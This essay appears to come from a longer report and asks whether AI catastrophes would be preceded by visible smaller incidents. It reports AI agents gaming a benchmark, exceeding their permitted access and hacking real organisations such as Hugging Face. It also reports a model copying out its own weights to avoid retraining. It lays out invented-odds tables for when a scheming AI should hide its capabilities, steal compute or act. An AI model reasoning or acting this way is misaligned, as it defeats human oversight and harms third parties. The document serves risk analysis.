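Companies and governments can also use their stronger models for defence. OpenAI's search for flaws in Linux, for example, produced a patch for each one it found. As long as the best models stay ahead of the ones that can spread, defenders can raise the ability needed to reach an R of 1. This helps most where somebody installs the patches, so it protects well-run servers, which have the valuable chips, better than forgotten TV boxes. The most likely early replicator is therefore one that survives on neglected devices with almost no valuable chips and does little.

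### Would anyone notice the failures?

Copies that die out could be precursor incidents, but only if somebody recognises them. A failed attempt on a company server leaves traces. The larger Qwen model and its files take up about 119 gigabytes, and running it keeps expensive chips busy. A security team could spot the files or the chip use, although AI companies move files of that size all the time.

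There may be nobody inspecting a household device. If the number of infected devices doubled every four days, a worm would take about twelve weeks to spread from one device to two million. After six weeks, it would have infected about 1,400. That is a long warning by the standards of computer security, but only if someone examined a few hundred slow TV boxes and found a language model on them. An investigator who deleted what looked like an ordinary worm would also delete the evidence.

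As with monkeypox, the length of each chain of infection would be more informative than the number of infected devices. Investigators could often work out its length from the times and sources of the infections, if they thought to check.

Developers now have less formal reason to measure this danger. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety framework originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the policies of 12 companies and found their measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", because the policies contained research plans where the researchers expected safeguards.

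### Why a capable system might wait

All of this assumes that a system that can spread will try to. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more troubling possibility, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with harmful aims cooperates while it is weak because people would otherwise shut it down or change it. As it gets cleverer, it gets better at cooperating. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it acts against people without warning. Bostrom pointed out that we should expect good behaviour under supervision from both a safe system and a dangerous one that understands its position, so we cannot use that behaviour to determine which we have.

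Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue, in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, that a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people stop it at the last moment. Nor do they expect the damage to grow gradually as AI improves. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, they write, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon.

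According to the argument for strategic restraint, people might get no warning even if AI progressed in small steps. Someone would build a system that could do moderate harm, such as shutting down a city's hospitals, before anyone built one that could defeat everybody. But if the weaker system thought ahead, it would realise that moderate harm would not achieve its aims and would provoke people into shutting it down or watching it more closely. It would therefore do nothing and conceal how capable it was. Its more capable successors would reason in the same way until one of them expected to win.

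Suppose a system cares only about eventually winning, and a failed attempt ends its chances. It should wait if its chance of surviving unchanged until a better moment, multiplied by its chance of winning then, is greater than its chance of winning now. The numbers below are invented.

| The system's situation | It believes acting now would win | It believes waiting would win | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
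| It can wait fairly safely | 2% | 50% × 60% = 30% | Waits |
| It expects people to replace it soon | 2% | 2% × 60% = 1.2% | Acts now |
| It can wait, but greatly overrates itself | 40% | 50% × 60% = 30% | Acts now |

In the second row, the system acts even though it will almost certainly fail, because it has little to lose. AI companies usually replace their leading models within a year, so this case may be common. A model would still have reason to hold back if it expected its successors to share its aims, or if it could influence their training.

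The same reasoning applies to smaller harms. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of eventually winning, and stealing some computing power would raise this to 33%. If there is a 20% chance that people would notice the theft and shut the system down, stealing lowers its overall chance of winning to about 26%, so it refrains. If the chance of being noticed and shut down is only 5%, stealing raises its overall chance to about 31%, so it goes ahead. The break-even point is about 9%. A system that reasons this way would avoid harms people are likely to notice but still cause some they are likely to miss, so a lack of known incidents is less reassuring than usual.

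### Would some systems act too early?

The most important reply, in the third row of the table, is that systems that overrate their chances would act first and usually fail, and people would see this. Language models make confident mistakes about many things, and no system could have practised defeating humanity, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to judge especially well how likely they are to succeed.

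Evidence from 2026 suggests that current systems show little restraint. In July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. AISI also points to similar incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including the July incident at OpenAI.

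More capable models have not been more restrained so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in simulated tests the model took unauthorised hostile action more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. If better models were learning to wait, we would expect the rate to fall. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such actions, so the result reflects what the model tried to do, and ordinary users would see fewer such actions.

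These agents overreached on an assigned task rather than waiting for a chance to pursue aims of their own. The results are therefore good evidence that today's AI causes visible trouble before it can cause a disaster, but weaker evidence about a future system that plans over months. A system that strategically held back would by definition not show up in such tests. AISI found that some models can hide their abilities when told to, but found no sign of models doing so unprompted in more than 2,700 test transcripts.

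Overconfidence makes a warning more likely, but some of the early attempts we are counting on as warnings would succeed and cause the catastrophe. In the table, a system whose real chance of winning is 2% has to overestimate it fifteenfold before acting now looks better than waiting, while a system whose real chance is 20% only has to overestimate it by half. Large misjudgements are presumably rarer than small ones, so many of the systems that act too early would be nearly ready. One in five attempts by systems with a 20% chance would succeed.

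Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would heed the failures anyway. They note that models have already tried to escape in laboratory settings, and that people more or less dismissed this because it happened rarely and in artificial situations. They expect slightly more competent attempts to seem familiar and be dismissed too. Unlike Bostrom's objection, theirs assumes that warnings will come. But a failure that closed a hospital would be harder to dismiss than one in a laboratory.

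### Many systems with different aims

Restraint prevents warnings only if nearly every capable system shows it. Suppose 100 different systems could each do moderate harm, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so openly. The chance that at least one does is 63%. With 500 systems, it is over 99%.

Real systems are not so independent. Millions of people may use one model, and if that model tends to wait, all its copies may wait. A few companies build most of the leading models with similar methods and data, so even different models may reason alike. But copies of the same model can still behave differently. AISI's agents faced the same challenge 122 times, and about one run in twelve went badly wrong. If a system failed to wait even a thousandth as often, and people used it millions of times a day, it would reveal itself quickly, provided that each use gave it the opportunity.

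Air and colleagues distinguish AI that spreads by its own choice from AI that criminals or governments deliberately set loose. Criminals have no reason to wait until AI can take over the world. They will use self-copying AI as soon as it makes money, and their early versions will break down in public. These failures would warn people about replication, because the copies would spread in the same way whoever started them. But people would learn little from them about whether an AI system might turn against its owners, and governments might go after the criminals without investigating that risk.

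### Does the argument need stable goals?

To wait for months, a system needs to keep the same aim across many separate conversations, most of which start without any memory of the others, and through any further training. There is little evidence that systems hold such aims. Air and colleagues write that current systems may not yet have persistent motivations to replicate, and that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests even as measured ability rose.

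Models do try to copy themselves when researchers create a reason for it. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model then tried to copy its own parameters out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The model acted to protect its existing values from change, which is one part of the treacherous turn. But it did so when it had little chance of success, and the researchers saw it.

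Stable aims could become more common. Companies are training AI to work on longer tasks, and a system trying to finish a long task does better if nobody switches it off partway. Memory is also improving, and the notes that helped small models set up new copies could in principle carry aims as well as instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor see this kind of deception as an engineering problem for developers to solve as they go, while Yudkowsky and Soares think developers understand their models too poorly to solve it.

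For now, the two routes to harm without warning mostly apply to different systems. A model small enough to run on TV boxes makes too many mistakes to carry out a long-term plan, so people should be able to find its early failures. The models most likely to be able to plan ahead are very large and have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and switch them off. This separation depends on small models remaining less capable, but Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4 at copying a model to a new machine.

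## Have smaller incidents already happened?

A developer can switch off a model in its own data centre only if somebody notices a problem. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's research systems attacked another company for days before OpenAI realised what was happening. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

An event has to meet four conditions to serve as a precursor incident. It has to arise in the same way as the catastrophe people fear, so that fixing its cause also makes the catastrophe less likely. It has to do much less harm. People have to notice it and know that AI was involved. And it has to come early enough for them to act. For example, a damaging computer worm that appears a week before a disastrous one fails the last condition.

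### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to see how much the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got onto the internet, which they were not supposed to have access to, and looked for ways to cheat on the test. They ran their own code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They took full control of one server and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had got into four accounts on other online services.

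The scale of the attack took longer to become clear. METR investigated the attack with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed only one or two agents were responsible. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

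The attack gained the agents nothing. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat because they believed it would check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this.

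Some agents refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing. One stopped because the attack was unauthorised, but resumed after another agent posted "GO". With 1,200 agents in contact, even a 90% refusal rate would have left 120 willing to go ahead.

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion. According to The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), it reported the attack to the FBI before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July. The company connected the two events the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

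OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. By OpenAI's timeline, an agent first reached the internet on 26 May, 46 days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

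Outsiders still cannot check everything that happened. METR and Redwood examined only 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier events in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) notes that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything when it published its findings in late August.

### What the attack was a warning of

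In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the attack a warning shot "to not make them smarter". The article also quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who was less alarmed. He said that people have dealt with cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the abilities that make models good at attacking also make them useful for defence. He added that OpenAI needs to raise money, and that investors take stories about dangerous models as evidence that the models are powerful.

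OpenAI's financial interest is a good reason to distrust how it described the break-in, but less reason to doubt the main facts, because Hugging Face announced the break-in first and METR took no payment for its review. Thickstun's point that such attacks are familiar is stronger, since people have broken into companies' servers for decades. But in this case no person chose the target or ordered the attack.

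Other critics object to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) says it unhelpfully treats software as human and hides more important issues. Ahmed (2026), in Fortune, also worries that the metaphor adds to the problem, and says the models went beyond limits that somebody should have set for them. The choice of word affects what people try to fix. If the cause was poor security around a test, better security should prevent a repeat. But if the models were willing to break rules for a better score, similar trouble could occur wherever people give them hard tasks.

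OpenAI's evidence supports both explanations. When its researchers added the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded it. Task difficulty mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

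The attack is therefore a good precursor for catastrophes in which agents do great damage while pursuing an ordinary task in a way nobody intended. It is a weaker precursor for an AI system that tries to take power for its own long-term ends, since these agents were pursuing a test score. It also adds important evidence about self-copying AI, because these agents found weaknesses in a real company that nobody had planted for them, whereas in the replication experiments researchers had planted the weaknesses that agents used to enter other computers. But the models were still running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the test.

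### Similar incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the tests.

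The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation despite the signs, and 15 real systems ran a malicious program it had published. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. This is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three separate accidents.

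AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs they attacked real people and organisations. It catalogued 19 unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, which makes this a near miss, but it warns that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful.

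More cases followed. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that OpenAI models had also hacked a real target because of the same mistake by Irregular. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) describes similar incidents involving models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, among others. News emerged in September that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Techdirt writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months.

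People disagree about how much these incidents have in common. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three of them at the same level on its scale for loss of control. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that they had different causes and need different fixes, and notes that none happened in ordinary commercial use. The firm is right that the agents got internet access in different ways. But in the OpenAI and AISI tests, and in at least two of Anthropic's three incidents, agents stuck on a hacking task turned to real targets, a shared cause that better-secured test systems would not remove.

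Milder incidents came before the July attack. METR's earlier *Documented AI Agent Incidents* included 24 cases from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. METR had also judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating. The incidents therefore increased in severity, from cheating on tests to breaking into companies.

However, these incidents came to light partly by luck. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic itself noticed them only after OpenAI's announcement led it to look. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. If Hugging Face had missed the attack on its servers, the public might have learned of the other incidents much later or not at all.

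### Five cases in biology

Anthropic published a different kind of evidence in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons:

- a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, intended for a military research institute
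- plans to study how bird flu adapts to mammals
- a grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system
- a collection of venom molecules, with software to optimise them, which the researcher described as a search for painkillers and other medicines
- the redesign of several toxins, in which the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports

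Anthropic's filters stopped only the chikungunya requests outright, though many headlines said the company had blocked these efforts. In the bird flu case, the filters pushed the researcher onto weaker models, which did mostly clerical work. The other three projects went largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the accounts, and in the smallpox-family case Claude Opus 5 helped draft the whole application in about an hour. Even the chikungunya block had a limited effect, because the people running the service that sent those requests regained access to Claude within days and built a system that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

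Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm or that the cases show an imminent threat. It separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harmful use.

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence at George Mason University, cautioned Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody can determine from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The viruses and bacteria involved already threaten public health, so there are good reasons to study them, and the United States military also funds research on infectious diseases. The scientists may have disguised their accounts to keep their work secret, or because they wanted the best tools and lived in countries where Anthropic does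 not offer them. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release, was more alarmed and called the cases "chilling" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

### Whether a blocked request counts

Nobody was hurt in the five cases, so they could be near misses at most, and whether they count as near misses depends on how close they came to harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a project is meant to produce a weapon, and that ten stages remain, each with an even chance of success. The chance that it ends in a working weapon is then about 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the cut-off that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for reactor events, so the project would count as a precursor by that standard, though the odds and the number of stages assumed here are guesses.

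These cases also involved working scientists, some with access to secure laboratories. The threshold argument is mainly about the route that worries people most, in which AI gives dangerous abilities to people who lack them. The cases are still relevant to the danger that a state might develop a weapon or a laboratory might accidentally release an enhanced virus.

Blocked requests help in estimating how many people might attempt an attack, which cannot be inferred from the absence of attacks. They provide little evidence of how many would succeed, because Anthropic sees what people ask but usually not what happens in the laboratory afterwards.

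Another case in the same report provided more of that information. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong, so the test apparently failed. Anthropic therefore learned how far the project had got while the group, as far as anyone knows, still had no working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

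In the biology cases, everyone else depends on what the company chooses to look for and publish. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic for its work but pointed out that it was voluntary. Gounder adds that no US law required the company to build the filter or publish the report. Thickstun says in ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that companies are making judgements for the whole of society without democratic oversight.

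Companies don't see everything that happens with their own models either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months.

### Cybercrime of many sizes

The record of incidents is much fuller for cybercrime. The same Anthropic report covers criminal and espionage operations between December 2025 and August 2026, with harm ranging from the deception of individuals to the theft of whole databases.

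| Operation | Who ran it | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Dating apps with AI characters posing as people | An app studio in China | At least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Theft from a political campaign platform | One French-speaking activist | About 140,000 records, some showing political opinions |
| Theft and extortion | A Russian-speaking criminal group | 26 gigabytes of data, for which it sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million |
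| Break-in at a software provider | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang | Data from about 200 of the provider's customers |
| Espionage | A group that Anthropic links to Russia | More than 20 organisations targeted, and over 300,000 identity records stolen from one of them |

These cases include medium-sized harms. Under the threshold argument, harms of this size would be missing for biological weapons. Anthropic chose the cases as its most notable, so they don't show how common harms of each size are. Attack methods have also spread. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that let AI carry out much of an attack by itself. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

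Victims of a theft often cannot tell whether the thief used AI, but Anthropic could because it had the attackers' conversations with Claude. It is harder to know how much of the damage AI caused, because the ShinyHunters gang was already stealing data before it had these tools, and there is no comparison group of similar criminals without AI. Anthropic argues that AI made the attacks faster, larger and deeper, which is plausible but much less certain than a controlled trial's result.

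Defenders also have to learn from these incidents quickly. The Russia-linked group's software checked whether security products had detected its malicious programs, and rewrote them until they went undetected. By the time defenders had studied one version, the group might already have been using another.

It is less clear that these crimes are precursors of the worst cyberattacks. Stealing customer records involves different steps from shutting down a power grid. The closest case was at an energy company, where the intruders claimed they could remotely change the current flowing through electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If that was true, a group that started with data theft had gained some control over physical equipment, and the company had a chance to fix the problem before anyone used it for something worse.

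### What changed as a result

The companies responded within weeks. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first found signs that Claude had reached the internet. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

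OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models in all tests and reinforcement learning that let them use tools. If a severe alarm goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. AISI is restricting internet access in its cybersecurity tests and adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works.

Governments responded more slowly and did less. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reports that Alabama opened an investigation. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log such incidents and for outsiders to investigate the most serious ones.

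Some other changes from the same months had different causes.

| Change | Did the incidents cause it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's search of past tests | Yes, after OpenAI's announcement |
| AISI's new controls on its tests | Yes, after its own incident |
| Alabama's investigation | Yes |
| Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk | At least partly |
| OpenAI's stronger research security and monitoring | Partly; OpenAI also cites the abilities of its Astra model |
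| OpenAI's slower release of Astra | Mainly no; OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities |
| President Trump's order creating a framework for vetting advanced models before release | No; he signed it in June |
| Anthropic's stronger biology filters | Mainly no; Anthropic's tests could no longer show that its models were safe without them |

The responses that clearly followed from the incidents mostly concern how companies test and train models. This makes sense, since the July attack began there and the organisations could change their own procedures without waiting for a new law. The last row of the table gives a contrasting case from biology, where Anthropic acted on test results before it had any public example of harm.

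### Which dangers have had precursors

Before agents did serious damage in pursuit of an assigned task, there were smaller incidents, and these led companies to change their practices. But the attack on Hugging Face came only two months after an agent first left a message for others, on 12 May. A government that took a year to respond to the early signs would have acted far too late.

AI-assisted cybercrime is also evidence against the claim that dangers appear without smaller incidents first, though the evidence is stronger for large thefts than for attacks on power or water supplies. As for self-sustaining AI, agents have broken into computers without help in a real case, but no AI is known to have made a chain of copies of itself outside researchers' experiments. These incidents show that some current systems act recklessly when they have little to gain, but they provide no evidence about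 a future system that waits to act until it can win.

For biological weapons, the claim remains untested. The five cases show that trained scientists want AI's help with research that could be dangerous, but in no known case has AI helped a beginner get partway to making a virus. If a beginner using an open-weight model got that far and failed in private, there might be no record of it.

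## Does the history of technology support expecting small failures first?

Nobody has yet seen AI take a beginner partway to a biological weapon, so people who expect small failures first have to argue from other technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument most fully. They see AI as a normal technology that will spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, while people learn to control it. History supports their argument for technologies that people use constantly and that can go slightly wrong, but much less for rare attempts at something that either fails completely or does enormous damage.

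### Earning access to important work

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, from April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a famous thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do so. They argue that nobody would give such a system that much power. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it. A system that takes commands too literally "would fail these earlier tests" long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions.

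Companies try a product first where failures are cheap, out of financial self-interest rather than special wisdom. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing. Waymo, which has a cautious reputation, now leads the field. Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause both failures, though this is a small sample.

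They also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as who will commit another crime. Most still rely on statistical methods that are decades old. Software that the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why institutions are cautious. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This case is evidence against expecting early tests to catch bad systems. But the tool's mistakes came one patient at a time, so hospitals had a chance to notice them.

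A deceptive system would be harder to catch, because it would deliberately behave well in early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and think developers have the advantage. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception. They can also add defences outside the model that work whether or not the model is honest.

The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a gap in this argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were still taking a test, so the damage happened during testing itself. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But they count the incidents as support for their "continuity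 hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. This is a fair reading for agents that break rules to finish a task, but the incidents are much weaker evidence about people who want to do harm.

### Attackers don't wait for adoption

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs and growth but not their view of AI's dangers. In the reply, they separated their argument about the economy from their argument about misuse. According to Thompson's summary, they think a technology normally goes through early "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did.

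In their reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that AI will probably change the economy slowly because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

The main reason to expect small failures first is that organisations insist on reliability. A hospital, for example, may spend years trying out a diagnostic tool, and the tool's weaknesses show up in that time. But nobody makes a terrorist prove that a model works on something less harmful first, so this reason doesn't apply to biological weapons, where a threshold looks most likely.

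Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept that attackers will win or that harm will jump. They point out that defenders have already adapted to an enormous improvement in finding software flaws. For years, programs called fuzzers have fed software unusual inputs until something breaks, on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders have gained the most because they have better access to the systems they test. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor stress the steps that remain after AI gives advice, such as obtaining materials and equipment and learning practical skills. Those steps delay the danger, but when a task requires every step to succeed, adding steps does not make the eventual rise in danger more gradual.

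They also accept that defenders can fall behind for a time. After the internet made self-spreading attacks possible, they write, the balance between attackers and defenders was briefly "completely upset", and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They think AI might upset it again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. People can recover from a bad year of cyberattacks. But if attackers had the advantage in biology for a year and one of them started an epidemic, catching up afterwards would not help defenders much.

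Narayanan had explained a year earlier why he expects a warning, when he and Cotra discussed how suddenly AI's dangers might emerge in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He thought that progress would be continuous by default and that researchers could make it more so by measuring it properly. He added that giving up on continuity would leave policy in a very bad place, with arguments that resemble a demand for costly preparations in case aliens land tomorrow. That comparison gives a reason to hope for gradual change but doesn't show that change will be gradual.

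Cotra asked Narayanan what he would do if a trial found that random high-school students could make smallpox with AI's help. He hoped that earlier tests would have shown how close AI was getting. If the result came as a surprise, he could see a case for some kind of pause, as long as openly available models were well behind the best ones. He also said that if no warning comes, the most likely reason will be that people did too little of the right kind of measurement. His confidence therefore rests partly on testing, which is different from expecting small accidents.

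He also worries that some safeguards make failure more sudden by keeping weak models from spreading. When weak models spread first, people can build up defences as the models improve, but they will have had no practice if the first model to spread is already very strong. This argument makes sense for cybercrime, where weak models make for weak attacks. It applies less to an all-steps task, because a weak model produces no attack to practise on.

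### Smooth but steep

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster change. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, even if hospitals and courts are cautious. The paper's main example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an untested update in July 2025. The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The paper also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions.

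The Grok episode partly supports each side. Grok failed early and in public, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of badly behaved systems, but it kept its users.

The AI Futures Project expects progress to be smooth but accelerating as AI takes over more AI research, rather than a single leap in ability. It compares this with Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". So both sides can agree that progress is continuous and still disagree about whether anyone can cope with it.

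History suggests that sudden jumps in technical progress are rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of ordinary progress would have produced the same gain. It finds an extremely low base rate for large jumps and no convincing reason to expect one from AI, though it leaves the question open. However, harm can still rise suddenly even when the technology progresses smoothly.

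Predicting from how rarely something happens can also fail when a correct prediction matters most. The AI Futures Project cites a column from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about Covid-19. Some people projected the growth in cases forward and expected a pandemic. Others thought the very bad scenarios were unlikely because the world usually doesn't change that fast. The second group's reasoning is right most of the time, but in this case it failed within weeks.

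The AI Futures Project compares AI deception to espionage. Ordinary computer security assumes that people know which programs they can trust, while the CIA has to worry about whether its own employees are Russian spies. A competent spy would do well in a junior job and get promoted, so good work at that level is weak evidence of loyalty.

By November 2025, the two camps agreed on a lot, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both expect AI to remain a normal technology until it can do virtually everything that the best people can do. Both accept that it would stop being normal if companies built and released such AI within a decade, though they disagree about whether this will happen. They also agree that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". This weakens the claim that misaligned systems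 will fail early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that other defences will catch what the tests miss, but their argument would then depend more on those defences than on the tests.

### The first nuclear reactor

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started what the US Department of Energy calls the first controlled, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The reactor was a pile of 330 tonnes of graphite blocks with about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide. It stood in a racquets court under a stadium, with no containment building. The threshold at which the reaction became self-sustaining was very sharp.

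Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, written in 2008 during a debate about how suddenly AI might take off, uses Fermi's atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, to show how much a tiny change can matter. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called k, and it works like the reproduction number of a disease. When k is 0.9994, each initial split leads to about 1,700 in total and the activity levels off. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its activity doubled every two minutes. Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes, when the activity had risen about 16,000-fold.

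Fermi had calculated that the pile would cross the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers, though someone who had watched the first 56 go up safely might have expected the next to make little difference. He could predict this because the team had already measured the materials in smaller experiments. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes separate tests of each main arrangement of uranium and graphite, including a metal one with a multiplication factor of 1.07. Small piles of such material stay safe because too many neutrons escape through the sides, so the team still had to work out how large a pile could get before too few escaped.

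The team could also predict the threshold as it built the full pile. Below the threshold, a pile multiplies the neutrons already present by 1/(1 − k). As k rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95, this multiplier rises from 5 to 10 to 20, but its reciprocal falls in a straight line, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05, and reaches zero at k = 1. Fermi's team therefore took readings during construction and worked out where the threshold was before reaching it. On the day the pile first crossed the threshold, Fermi had a control rod withdrawn in steps and predicted where the recorder's pen would level off. Before the last step, he predicted that the pen would keep climbing.

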